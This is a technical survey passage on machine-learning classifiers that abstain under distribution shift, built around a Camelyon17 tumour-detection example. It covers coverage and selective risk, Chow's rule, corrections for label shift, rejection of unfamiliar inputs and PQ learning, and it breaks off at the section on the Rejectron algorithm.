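# Abstention and rejection options for machine learning under distribution shift

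## Distribution shift and the three responses to it

Abstention, or rejection, is a machine learning system's option not to answer an input. A tumour detector with this option labels the tissue images it will probably get right and leaves the rest to a pathologist. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) dates the idea to at least 1970. The standard way of evaluating abstention assumes that the inputs a system receives in use resemble the ones its developers tested it on.

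Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. Developers normally use the earlier data to set the rule for when the model should abstain as well, so a shift can make both the model's answers and the rule meant to screen out bad ones less reliable.

### A tumour detector at a new hospital

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. Most also give each label a number that one can read as a probability, and the largest number is the classifier's confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so about 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are right.

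Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists outlined the tumours on fifty of the slides, ten from each hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, includes those fifty slides, cut into 455,954 small patches. The task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Models are trained on patches from three hospitals, tuned on a fourth and tested on the fifth, which Koh and colleagues chose because its patches looked the most distinctive.

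Koh and colleagues' standard network, trained from scratch, correctly labelled 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of patches from the fifth hospital. Half of all patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50%. To test whether the fifth hospital's slides were just harder to read, they moved one of its ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. It would not have risen so much if the patches were inherently hard to classify. The shift therefore explains a good part of the gap, and probably more than adding this one slide could recover.

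The older method still does worse at new hospitals. A rerun in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) scored 96.6% at the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two others. Newer classifiers can start from better features, produced by pathology foundation models. These are large networks, pretrained on huge numbers of tissue images, that turn an image patch into a list of numerical features, which a small classifier then uses to label the patch. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) tested linear classifiers on the features of eight foundation models across all twenty ordered pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals. The mean AUROC, the chance that a random tumour patch scores higher than a random normal one, ranged from 0.885 to 0.996 depending on the model.

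Ranking patches well does not guarantee usable confidence. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (Zheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared five classifiers at the fifth hospital and reported accuracies from 54.8% to 97.3%. The best was a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that averages over many functions compatible with the training data. A small neural network using the same foundation-model features ranked patches well, with an AUROC of 0.956, but it labelled only 81.1% of them correctly and missed 37.7% of the tumour patches. Half the patches contained tumour, so these misses account for the entire 18.9% error rate. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was also 18.9 percentage points, about what would result if the network were nearly certain of every label, including the wrong ones. These figures come from a single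 training run, so the exact values are uncertain. But if the pattern is real, a rule such as "answer when confidence exceeds 90%" would have accepted the wrong label for most of the missed tumour patches.

### Kinds of shift

If $X$ is the image and $Y$ is its correct label, their joint distribution factors as either $P(X)P(Y|X)$ or $P(Y)P(X|Y)$. Shifts are usually named by which factor changes.

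- **Covariate shift** changes $P(X)$ and leaves $P(Y|X)$ alone. A laboratory that stains its slides a deeper purple produces different images, but a pathologist would give any particular image the same label as before.
- **Label shift** changes $P(Y)$ and leaves $P(X|Y)$ alone. A hospital that receives sicker patients has more tumour patches, and each kind of patch looks as it always did.
- **Concept shift** changes $P(Y|X)$. Two hospitals might disagree on whether a few stray tumour cells count as a tumour, and then the same image has two correct labels.

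The *WILDS* version of Camelyon17 contains little label shift because Koh and colleagues balanced the classes in every split. Class frequencies vary widely in the raw slides, and Koyun found that dividing one hospital's patches by slide would give tumour prevalences from 0.1% to 83%. Koyun also tested source-target pairs in which the meaning of the positive class changed along with the tissue, for instance by training on tumours and testing on types of colon polyp. AUROC fell to roughly 0.5, which is chance level. On these pairs, extra training labels from the source worsened calibration at the target in 28 of 32 combinations of model and pair, compared with 10 of 160 between Camelyon17 hospitals, where the definition of tumour stays fixed.

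Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, estimated how much of the accuracy drop between hospitals in Camelyon17 comes from changes in $P(X)$ and how much from changes in $P(Y|X)$. They trained a linear model for each hospital, then reweighted the data to estimate how its accuracy would change if only one of these factors shifted to match another hospital. Each factor's share of the drop is its Shapley value, which averages its effect over the orders in which the two factors can change. Most of the drop was attributed to $P(X)$, which is consistent with earlier work that blamed staining. Reweighting can only change the proportions of images already present at the first hospital, so the attribution is least reliable when the shift is largest and the second hospital's images look unlike any at the first.

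Zhang and colleagues stress that many shifts do not harm a given model, and some even raise its accuracy. Koh and colleagues found several real datasets whose shifts caused no appreciable drop in performance and left them out of *WILDS*. The benchmark is therefore a collection of harmful shifts, so its performance drops do not show how often shifts are harmful.

### Detect, adapt, abstain

If the detector moves to a sixth hospital, the staff there can try to detect the shift by comparing a batch of incoming patches with a reference batch from the training hospitals. This requires only unlabelled data. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) used statistical tests to check for a shift when a tumour detector moves from a mix of Camelyon17 hospitals to a single one. Such a test is useful because the detector's accuracy ranged from 75.9% to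 92.6% between hospitals.

An alarm of this kind applies to a whole batch and does not show whether the change is harmful. Foundation models make changes very easy to detect. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten models tested strongly encode the medical centre in their features. According to the summary of those results in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre can be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from the features of every model but one. A novelty detector would therefore raise an alarm at nearly any new hospital, whether or not the change was harmful. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) addresses this by tracking the model's outputs as well as the incoming images, but confirming harm still requires labels.

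The staff can also adapt the model. With labels from the new hospital, they can retrain it. The one-slide experiment gives an idea of how much labelled data this takes, since a slide with about 6% of the test hospital's patches raised accuracy by twelve points. Without labels, they can use test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. This method has to assume something about how images and labels are still related.

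The detector can also abstain on the patches it is likely to get wrong. This leaves the model unchanged, and the detector decides separately for each patch. Abstaining requires a fallback to handle rejected cases, because otherwise the rejected patches go unread. Here the fallback is a pathologist, and in other applications it could be a simpler rule or a safe stop.

### Coverage and selective risk

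A selective classifier is a classifier paired with a selector, which decides which inputs the classifier answers. The selector works from a risk score, a number that ranks inputs by how likely the answer is to be wrong. One minus the confidence is a common choice. For a classifier $h$ with confidence $c$ that answers whenever $c(X)$ is at least a threshold $t$, two quantities describe what happens:

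$$\text{coverage}(t) = P\big(c(X) \ge t\big), \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = P\big(h(X) \ne Y \mid c(X) \ge t\big).$$

Coverage is the fraction of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose ten patches have confidences 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.79, 0.71, 0.62 and 0.55, and the answers at 0.90, 0.71 and 0.55 are wrong.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
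|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered. Here the risk is zero up to 40% coverage, rises to 20% when the fifth patch adds the first mistake, falls to 14% after two more correct answers, and ends at 30%. The risk at full coverage depends only on the classifier, because no patches are rejected. At lower coverage, it also depends on how the patches are ranked. A perfect ranking would put the three mistakes last and keep the risk at zero up to 70% coverage, whereas a random ranking would keep it around 30% throughout.

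The choice of a point on the curve depends on practical constraints. A hospital may set a risk cap, an upper limit on selective risk, and maximize coverage within it. If its pathologists can read only a limited number of rejected patches, it may instead set a coverage floor and minimize risk while meeting that floor. A given classifier cannot satisfy some combinations of cap and floor. In the example, no threshold gives 80% coverage at 10% risk.

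Both probabilities in the definition are taken over a distribution of patients, and a shift changes that distribution while the threshold stays the same. Suppose the hospital carries the threshold of 0.75 to a new site, where nine in ten patches clear it and four of every nine answers are wrong. Coverage has risen from 70% to 90%, which looks like an improvement, but selective risk has tripled to 44%. The hospital can read coverage from the system's logs but needs labels to measure the risk. Koyun's results suggest that the new site matters a lot, since average calibration error varied about twice as much with the hospital that used the classifier as with the hospital that trained it.

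### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues divide rejections by their cause. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label. This can happen because the classes overlap, so that near-identical inputs have different labels, or because the model is too simple for the true boundary. More training data does not fix either problem. Novelty rejection applies to an input unlike anything in the training set, where the model has to extrapolate. Examples include outliers from a broken sensor, images altered to fool the classifier, and data that has drifted over time.

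An ordinary classifier, such as a neural network or a logistic regression, learns $P(Y|X)$ but not which images were common in training. Its confidence drops for ambiguous images near the boundary between classes, but can stay high for novel images far from that boundary. Rejecting novel inputs also requires some model of $P(X)$, such as the distance to the nearest training examples.

A move between hospitals can raise both, most obviously novelty. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that three of the Camelyon17 hospitals used 3DHistech scanners, while the other two used Philips and Hamamatsu scanners. It trains on the first three hospitals and tests selective classification on the other two, so every test image comes from a type of scanner absent from training.

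Covariate shift can increase ambiguity, even though by definition it doesn't change the correct label of any image. More of the new hospital's patches may fall where the classes already overlapped, for example because its patients tend to have smaller tumours. The classifier's features also discard information, so normal tissue in a dark stain can have the same features as tumour in a pale one. The classes then overlap in the features even though no pathologist would confuse the images, and covariate shift in the pixels becomes concept shift in the features. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* provides some evidence of this kind of confusion, tracing classification errors to images of other classes from the same centre.

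Novelty is a poor predictor of error. The Gaussian process of Zheng and colleagues correctly labelled 97.3% of patches from a hospital it had never trained on. If a selector had declined every patch there as unfamiliar, pathologists would have had to label all of them to avoid errors on 2.7%.

### Three separate literatures

The three responses are closely related but have mostly developed separately, most likely because each field settled early on its own measure of success. Researchers studying rejection plot accuracy against the rejection rate on test data that represent the deployment setting. Tests for shift are compared by how often they detect a change at a fixed false alarm rate, without measuring what happens to the patients afterwards. Work on robustness and adaptation usually reports accuracy over all the test data. The Camelyon17 leaderboard in *WILDS*, for instance, averages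 accuracy over every patch, so a model would gain nothing by abstaining when it is likely to be wrong.

The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues shows the same separation from within the rejection literature. Its chapter on neighbouring fields covers uncertainty quantification, anomaly detection, active learning and the learning of new classes, but has no entry for adapting a model to a shifted distribution. Hendrickx and colleagues also found no standard benchmark for rejection, so researchers working on the other two responses had no shared dataset through which they might have encountered it.

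### What proofs, experiments and observation can establish

Unlike an experiment, a proof about abstention holds for every distribution that meets its assumptions, including those of hospitals nobody has yet visited. But those assumptions can be hard to satisfy or check. Chow's rule, the classic method for choosing the best threshold, requires the true class probabilities, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn against using it with estimated ones. Assumptions about shift are often more of a problem, because unlabelled images can show that $P(X)$ has changed but never that $P(Y|X)$ has stayed the same. A hospital using a theorem that assumes covariate shift must therefore decide on other grounds whether that assumption holds.

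Benchmark experiments replace the assumption with a particular shift and measure what happens. They can also isolate a cause, as the one-slide experiment did, but their results may not generalize to other shifts. Koh and colleagues trained the same network from ten random starting points, and its accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Accuracy at the fourth hospital averaged 84.9%, so a study that tested only there would have reported less than half the drop seen at the fifth. Results from artificial shifts generalize even less well. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand digitally corrupted images but fail when the images come from a different dataset. Camelyon17 is also a balanced sample of tissue patches, whereas a clinic treats patients, and both Zheng and colleagues and Koyun decline to draw clinical conclusions from it.

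Observing a deployed system provides information that a benchmark leaves out, above all about the fallback. A dataset of patches doesn't show whether the pathologist has time for the rejected ones and reads them well. But the answers that a deployed system does give often go unchecked, so the selective risk may stay unknown for exactly the cases that matter. It is also hard to separate the effects of changes that happen together. If a hospital installs a new scanner in the month that it hires two more pathologists, and fewer tumours are missed afterwards, nobody can tell from the records which change was responsible.

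## Proofs about the best rejection rule when the distribution is known

The oldest results about abstention assume that the true probability of every label is known for every input. No real system has these probabilities, but assuming them lets us derive the best rejection rule exactly and then see which parts of it a shift would change.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $c$. (Here $c$ is a price, not a confidence.) If the system answers input $x$ with label $y$, the expected cost is the probability that $y$ is wrong. The cheapest label is therefore the most probable one, and its expected cost is

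$$r(x) = 1 - \max_y P(y|x).$$

The conditional risk $r(x)$ is the chance of an error on an input $x$. Rejecting any input incurs the same loss $c$, so the system should answer when $r(x) \le c$, which is when the top class probability is at least $1-c$. The average loss over all inputs is a weighted sum of the expected losses on single inputs, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss on each input also minimizes the average.

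With $c = 0.2$, five rejections add up to the same loss as one error, so a tumour detector should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. With two classes, the top probability is always at least 50%, so there is no reason to reject anything when $c$ is 0.5 or above.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the rule to a 1957 paper by Chow. Chow's better-known paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), adds that the error rate follows directly from the rejection rate at each threshold. To see why, suppose that raising the threshold on $r(x)$ from 10% to 11% lets in another 2% of inputs. Each of them has an error probability between 10% and 11%, so together they add about 0.2 percentage points of errors. If $R(s)$ is the fraction of inputs rejected at threshold $s$, adding up these steps gives the fraction of all inputs that the system answers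 wrongly at threshold $t$:

$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s \, dR(s).$$

No labels appear in this formula. A hospital that had the true class probabilities could work out its error rate from unlabelled patches alone.

### A floor or a cap instead of a price

A price for rejection can be hard to name, for example when errors harm patients and rejections take up staff time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, study the coverage floor and the risk cap, which don't need one. With a floor $\omega$ or a cap $\lambda$, the problems are

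$$\min \ \text{selective risk} \ \text{ subject to } \ \text{coverage} \ge \omega, \qquad\quad \max \ \text{coverage} \ \text{ subject to } \ \text{selective risk} \le \lambda.$$

They prove that the most probable label is still the right answer to give, and that a selector of the same form solves both problems:

$$\text{probability of answering } x = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x) < \gamma, \\ \tau & \text{if } r(x) = \gamma, \\ 0 & \text{if } r(x) > \gamma. \end{cases}$$

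The best selector sorts inputs by conditional risk and answers from the safest upwards. This follows from an exchange argument. If a selector answers some inputs while rejecting an equal number of safer ones, swapping the two lowers the selective risk and leaves coverage unchanged. Under a coverage floor, the best selector stops when it has answered enough inputs to meet the floor. Under a risk cap, it stops when the average risk of its answers reaches $\lambda$. The last inputs it accepts can be riskier than the cap, because the safer ones bring down the average.

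The selector has to randomize when many inputs share the risk $\gamma$ and the constraint allows it to answer only some of them. With continuous inputs, such ties usually have probability zero, so a plain threshold is enough. Franc and colleagues extend these results to losses other than counting errors, with $r(x)$ as the expected loss. They describe the general solution of both problems as previously unknown, although *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* credits Chow with solving the coverage version in 1957.

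### How covariate shift affects each rule

Suppose a system receives three groups of inputs, and within each group every input has the same conditional risk.

| Group | Error rate | Share of traffic before | Share of traffic after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Only the mix of groups changes, so this is pure covariate shift. Under a 5% risk cap, the system can at first answer all of A and B. It answers 90 of every 100 inputs and gets 4.2 of them wrong on average, a selective risk of 4.7%. A randomizing selector could also answer 8.6% of group C and stay within the cap.

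After the shift, answering A and B produces 3.4 errors in 50 answers, or 6.8%, so the system breaks its cap even though no input has become harder. To meet the cap, it can answer all of A but only 40% of B, which cuts coverage to 32%. Without randomization, it could answer only A.

Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$ also accepts A and B, and it does not need to change under the shift. The table compares it with three alternatives.

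| Rule | Coverage before | Selective risk before | Coverage after | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, $c = 0.2$ | 90% | 4.7% | 50% | 6.8% |
| 5% cap, threshold recomputed | 90.9% | 5.0% | 32% | 5.0% |
| 90% floor, threshold recomputed | 90% | 4.7% | 90% | 21.6% |
| Answer only if $r(x) \le 5\%$ | 60% | 2.0% | 20% | 2.0% |

Under covariate shift, $r(x)$ stays the same, so the order of the inputs from safest to riskiest does too. Chow's rule also stays the same, because it compares $r(x)$ with a fixed penalty for rejecting, and neither depends on how common $x$ is. The threshold $\gamma$ for a cap on risk or a floor on coverage depends on the whole distribution, as Franc and colleagues point out, so a hospital using the model at a new site has to recompute it. If the hospital knew the true class probabilities, it could do this with unlabelled inputs. In practice, developers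 set the threshold on a finite labelled sample, which raises further problems even without a shift.

After the shift, Chow's rule is still optimal, but only in the sense that it has the lowest loss under the stated penalties. Its loss per 100 inputs rises from 6.2 to 13.4, compared with 15.2 for the rule that meets the cap. Chow's rule does not guarantee a particular average error rate, so a hospital that adopted it because it happened to give 4.7% would no longer get that rate.

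The rule in the last row of the table does limit the average error under any shift in the mix of inputs. If every answered input has a risk of at most 5%, their average risk is also at most 5%, whatever the mix. However, the rule lowers coverage by 30 points even before any shift.

The penalty for rejecting an input, $c$, may also not stay fixed. Rejections in the example rise from 10% to 50% of traffic, and pathologists who can comfortably read 10% may fall badly behind at 50%. A coverage floor would keep rejections within what they can read. Under Chow's rule, $c$ should instead rise with the backlog, and once it passed 0.4 the system would answer everything, including group C. The penalty can also differ between inputs, because a pathologist misreads some patches more often than others. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives rules for deferring to an expert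 and shows that one of them amounts to Chow's rule on a distribution reweighted to account for that expert.

### Correcting for label shift

Label shift changes the class probabilities themselves, so even Chow's rule needs a correction. If the class frequencies move from $P(y)$ to $Q(y)$ while $P(x|y)$ stays fixed, Bayes' rule gives

$$Q(y|x) = \frac{P(y|x)\, Q(y)/P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y'|x)\, Q(y')/P(y')}.$$

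The numerator multiplies each old probability by how much more common its class has become, and the denominator makes the results add up to one.

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of tumour and normal patches moves to a clinic where 10% of patches contain tumour. The correction divides the odds of tumour by nine, so a patch with an 80% tumour probability, or odds of 4 to 1, drops to 31%. With $c = 0.2$, the detector would have answered "tumour" before and should now reject. A patch that had a 50% tumour probability is now 90% likely to be normal, so the detector can answer it. On the scale of the old probabilities, the rejection band moves from 20–80% to 69–97%.

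The clinic usually doesn't know its new class frequencies, because incoming patches have no labels. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) estimate them by starting from a guess, using it to correct every patch's class probabilities, averaging the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeating until the guess stops changing.

*A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance* (Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje, 2018) uses this correction to choose rejections for measures of success other than accuracy. One such measure is sensitivity at 99% specificity, the fraction of positive cases a system catches when it may raise a false alarm on only 1% of the negatives. Errors have no fixed penalty under such a measure, because the measure depends on how the system ranks all the cases together. The method first calibrates the model on held-out data. It then uses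 the calibrated probabilities in place of the missing labels to estimate how much the measure would improve if the system rejected a given set of inputs, and rejects the set with the largest estimated gain. When the measure is accuracy, the method rejects the least confident answers.

Chow's rule minimizes the total loss from errors and rejections, but it can do harm if a hospital judges the system by another measure. Shrikumar and colleagues tested rejection methods on grading diabetic eye disease, without distribution shift, using weighted kappa, which scores agreement between two sets of grades beyond what chance would produce. Rejecting the 30% of images with the lowest confidence, as Chow's rule would, reduced kappa from 0.81 to 0.75, while their method raised it to 0.89.

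Shrikumar and colleagues also simulated a label shift by training a sentiment classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews, then testing it on twice as many negative reviews as positive ones. Sensitivity at 99% specificity was 36% without abstention. Rejecting 30% of reviews raised it to 62% with the uncorrected probabilities and 71% with the corrected ones. An older method, which searches the validation data for a separate threshold for each class, reached 70% with the uncorrected probabilities but only 59% with the corrected ones. Shrikumar and colleagues suspect that its thresholds overfit the validation set. This fits the three-group example, but the evidence is mixed, because the correction helped the older method at a 15% rejection rate.

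### Ranking by the odds of being right

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) treats ranking inputs as a hypothesis test between "the classifier is right about this input" and "the classifier is wrong". Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among tests that reject the same fraction of correct answers, a threshold on the likelihood ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ accepts the fewest wrong ones.

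This turns out to be the same ranking as before. If $\pi$ is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{1-r(x)}{r(x)} = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The last factor is the same for every input, so sorting by the likelihood ratio is equivalent to sorting by conditional risk. For the same reason, covariate shift rescales the ratio without changing the order. The lemma adds another quantity to estimate, so one can compare a new input with the classifier's past successes and failures instead of trusting the classifier's probabilities.

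Heng and Soh build two scores this way. One fits Gaussian distributions to the features of correctly and wrongly classified training examples, and the other compares the distances from a new input to its nearest neighbours in each set. They prove that the Gaussian score is optimal if the features are Gaussian. The proof for the nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume Gaussian features, but it holds only in the limit of infinitely many examples.

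Ordinary confidence is an optimal score for deciding which inputs to reject if it equals the true chance of being right on every input. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposes another score, the margin between the two largest logits, which are the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. With two classes, the margin is optimal under the same condition as confidence. With more classes, this is approximately true if the top two hold nearly all the probability. When there are many classes, multiplying all the logits by a positive constant can change how inputs rank by confidence but not how they rank by margin, so the margin is less sensitive to this common form of miscalibration.

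Heng and Soh tested these scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on six shifted variants that include sketches and digitally corrupted images. Each shifted test set also contained original ImageNet photographs. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, rescaled so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

| Score | CLIP, all seven datasets | EVA, four datasets | Amazon reviews, shifted |
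|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Logit margin | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Best combination | 0.163 | 0.157 | 0.387 |

CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, and EVA is a conventionally trained image classifier. For images, the best combination adds one of the new distance scores to the margin, but the margin alone provides more than four fifths of the improvement over confidence and requires no record of past mistakes. For reviews, the margin is slightly worse than confidence, and the best combination, which adds one of the new distance scores to confidence, gains little.

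Heng and Soh prove that a combined score is optimal if the densities factor in a particular way. If either score were optimal by itself, adding the other could not improve the ranking, so the gains from combining them suggest that neither was. The area under the curve averages over all thresholds. It measures whether the safest inputs come first, not whether a threshold chosen on photographs would keep the same error rate on sketches.

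### Rejecting likely errors and unfamiliar inputs together

The rules above assume that every input has one of the known labels. A tumour detector might instead receive a patch of some tissue it was never trained on, for which none of its answers is right. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, model the incoming data as a mixture of familiar inputs from $P_{\text{in}}$ and unfamiliar ones from $P_{\text{out}}$. Rejecting a familiar input costs $c_{\text{in}}$, answering an unfamiliar one costs $c_{\text{out}}$, and a wrong answer on a familiar one costs $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$. Comparing the cost of answering with the cost of rejecting at each $x$, as in Chow's derivation, gives the best rule, which is to reject when

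$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\, r(x) + c_{\text{out}}\, \frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

Here $r(x)$ is the conditional risk for familiar inputs. When $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, the density ratio has no effect and the rule reduces to Chow's rule with threshold $c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$. When $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, the rule depends only on the density ratio, which measures how unfamiliar the input is.

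In between, the rule adds the two kinds of evidence together. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.4$, the system should reject a patch with a 2% error risk only if the density ratio exceeds 0.225. For a patch with a 15% risk, a ratio above 0.0625 is enough. Above a 20% risk, the system should reject the patch whatever its density ratio.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, obtain the same linear combination from a constrained problem that requires the system to answer at least a given fraction of familiar inputs. The best rule for this problem does not depend on the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar, which is convenient because that fraction is usually unknown and often changes. If the constraint set a minimum on total coverage instead, the best rule would depend on that fraction.

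Confidence cannot replace the density ratio. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of belonging to a class that was absent from training, a 9% chance of being a cat and a 1% chance of being a dog. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs splits all the probability between those two classes, so its confidence in "cat" is 90%. If a second image is certainly a cat or a dog, with a 60% chance of being a cat, its confidence is 60%. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the classifier would label the first image and reject the second, although "cat" has a 9% chance of being right for the first and a 60% chance for the second. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind no fixed confidence threshold matches the best rule.

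But the density ratio is hard to obtain. Franc, Paplham and Prusa prove that no algorithm can learn a nearly optimal selector from familiar data alone if it has to work for every possible $P_{\text{out}}$. The same training set is compatible with many kinds of unfamiliar input, which require different selectors. Both papers therefore propose methods that also use unlabelled inputs collected during deployment. A second classifier learns to distinguish these inputs from the training inputs, and its output, corrected for the familiar inputs among the unlabelled ones, provides an estimate of the density ratio.

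Narasimhan and colleagues prove that using estimates in place of the true quantities increases the loss by at most a constant times the average error in the estimated class probabilities and density ratio. This average weights familiar and unfamiliar inputs equally, but nobody has labels to check the class probabilities on the unfamiliar inputs.

Their experiments also show that the combined rule's performance depends heavily on the density ratio. With ImageNet as the familiar data and no unfamiliar examples in training, one version of the rule beat all the rival methods on five of eight kinds of unfamiliar image. It did worse than confidence alone on the other three, which they attribute to a score that was poor at recognizing those images as unfamiliar.

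### When the probabilities are only estimates

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between error and rejection when the class probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. These thresholds can help on data similar to the data used to set them. After a shift, errors in the probabilities can affect this tradeoff differently.

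Suppose a model can't distinguish the three groups and reports an 8.2% chance of error on every input. This equals the average error rate in the original traffic, so the model is perfectly calibrated on that traffic. With $c = 0.2$, Chow's rule has the model answer every input. After the shift, 23.4% of its answers are wrong. The shift doesn't change the relation between inputs and labels, and Chow's rule with the true probabilities would still reject group C.

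So the proof that Chow's rule stays optimal under covariate shift requires probabilities that are right for each kind of input separately, including kinds that were rare when the developers checked the probabilities. Calibration alone is not enough. Group C made up a tenth of the original traffic but supplies half of all inputs after the shift. A labelled sample of 200 cases from the original traffic would contain only about 20 from group C.

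## Proofs about rejection when the test distribution is arbitrary

Chow's rule needs class probabilities that stay correct after a shift, which are unavailable in practice. Another line of proofs instead assumes that one fixed function $f$, from a known class of functions $C$, gives every input its correct label both before and after the shift. The learner, which is the algorithm that produces the classifier, receives labelled examples from a training distribution $P$. It must then handle inputs from a test distribution $Q$, which can differ from $P$ in any way.

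### Why always answering is unsafe

Suppose all the training inputs lie in one region. Unless $C$ is very restrictive, it contains functions that agree in that region and give opposite labels elsewhere. The learner can't tell from the training data which of them is right, so if $Q$ lies outside the region, a learner that must always answer may get every test input wrong.

More varied training data don't remove the danger. A trained classifier usually still gets a few inputs wrong, and $Q$ may consist mostly of those inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a hostile and an innocent example. A spammer who finds one explicit image that a filter misses can keep sending copies of it. A lung-scan classifier trained before 2019 may receive a cluster of COVID-19 scans that each look normal individually. Many older guarantees exclude such cases by assuming that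 $P$ and $Q$ overlap. Density-ratio weighting, for example, requires a limit on how much more common any input can be under $Q$ than under $P$.

The option to reject helps, but often only if the learner can also see unlabelled test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show this with points on a line, where the correct label is positive inside an unknown interval and negative outside it.

If the training data include positive examples, the learner can answer "positive" between the outermost ones, reject inputs in the gap between each of those and the nearest negative example outside it, and answer "negative" beyond those negatives. None of these answers can be wrong, wherever the test inputs fall.

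If every training example is negative, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training points. Rejecting every gap would leave almost nothing to answer, but answering "negative" in every gap would misclassify most test inputs if $Q$ put most of them inside the interval. With unlabelled test inputs, the learner can count how many fall in each gap, reject any gap that holds more than $k$, and answer "negative" elsewhere. It makes at most $k$ errors because the interval fits inside a single gap.

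With 1,000 training points, 1,000 test points and $k = 20$, the learner misclassifies at most 2% of the test points. If 300 test points fall in one gap, the learner rejects all 300. Without a shift, the chance that any gap contains more than 20 test points is below one in 2,000, so the learner would almost never reject anything.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this idea into a general definition. A PQ learner takes labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$, and returns a classifier $h$ with a set $S$ of inputs that it will answer. For any $P$, any $Q$ and any $f$ in $C$, it must with high probability satisfy

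$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\big(x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad\quad \Pr_{x \sim P}\big(x \notin S\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

The first condition limits errors on the new data, and the second limits rejections on the old data. The second condition uses the old data, even though the system no longer receives them, because no learner can guarantee few rejections under $Q$, which may lie entirely where the training data provide no information. Without any limit on rejections, the learner could avoid all errors by rejecting everything. The limit on $P$ prevents this by requiring the learner to keep answering familiar inputs.

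The first condition is weaker than a risk cap because it counts errors as a fraction of all test inputs, not just the answered ones. A learner that answers 10% of $Q$ can meet a 1% error limit with a selective risk of 10%.

Few rejections on $P$ do imply something about $Q$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Rejection is one such event, so

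$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}(x \notin S) \ \le \ \Pr_{x \sim P}(x \notin S) + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

In the earlier three-group example, the distance is 0.4, because group C grows from 10% to 50% of traffic and no other group grows. A selector that rejects 1% of the old traffic can therefore reject at most 41% of the new. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a bound that is often much tighter. No group in the example became more than five times as common, so the rejection rate can grow at most fivefold, to 5%.

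Neither bound is likely to reassure a hospital. If a classifier can tell which of two equally represented hospitals a patch came from 96% of the time, the total variation distance between the hospitals' patch distributions is at least 0.92. Classifiers can identify the medical centre from pathology foundation model features with about that accuracy. A PQ learner using those features could reject nearly every patch from a new hospital and still meet its guarantee.

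### How Rejectron decides what to reject

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for inputs on which the training data leave room for disagreement.

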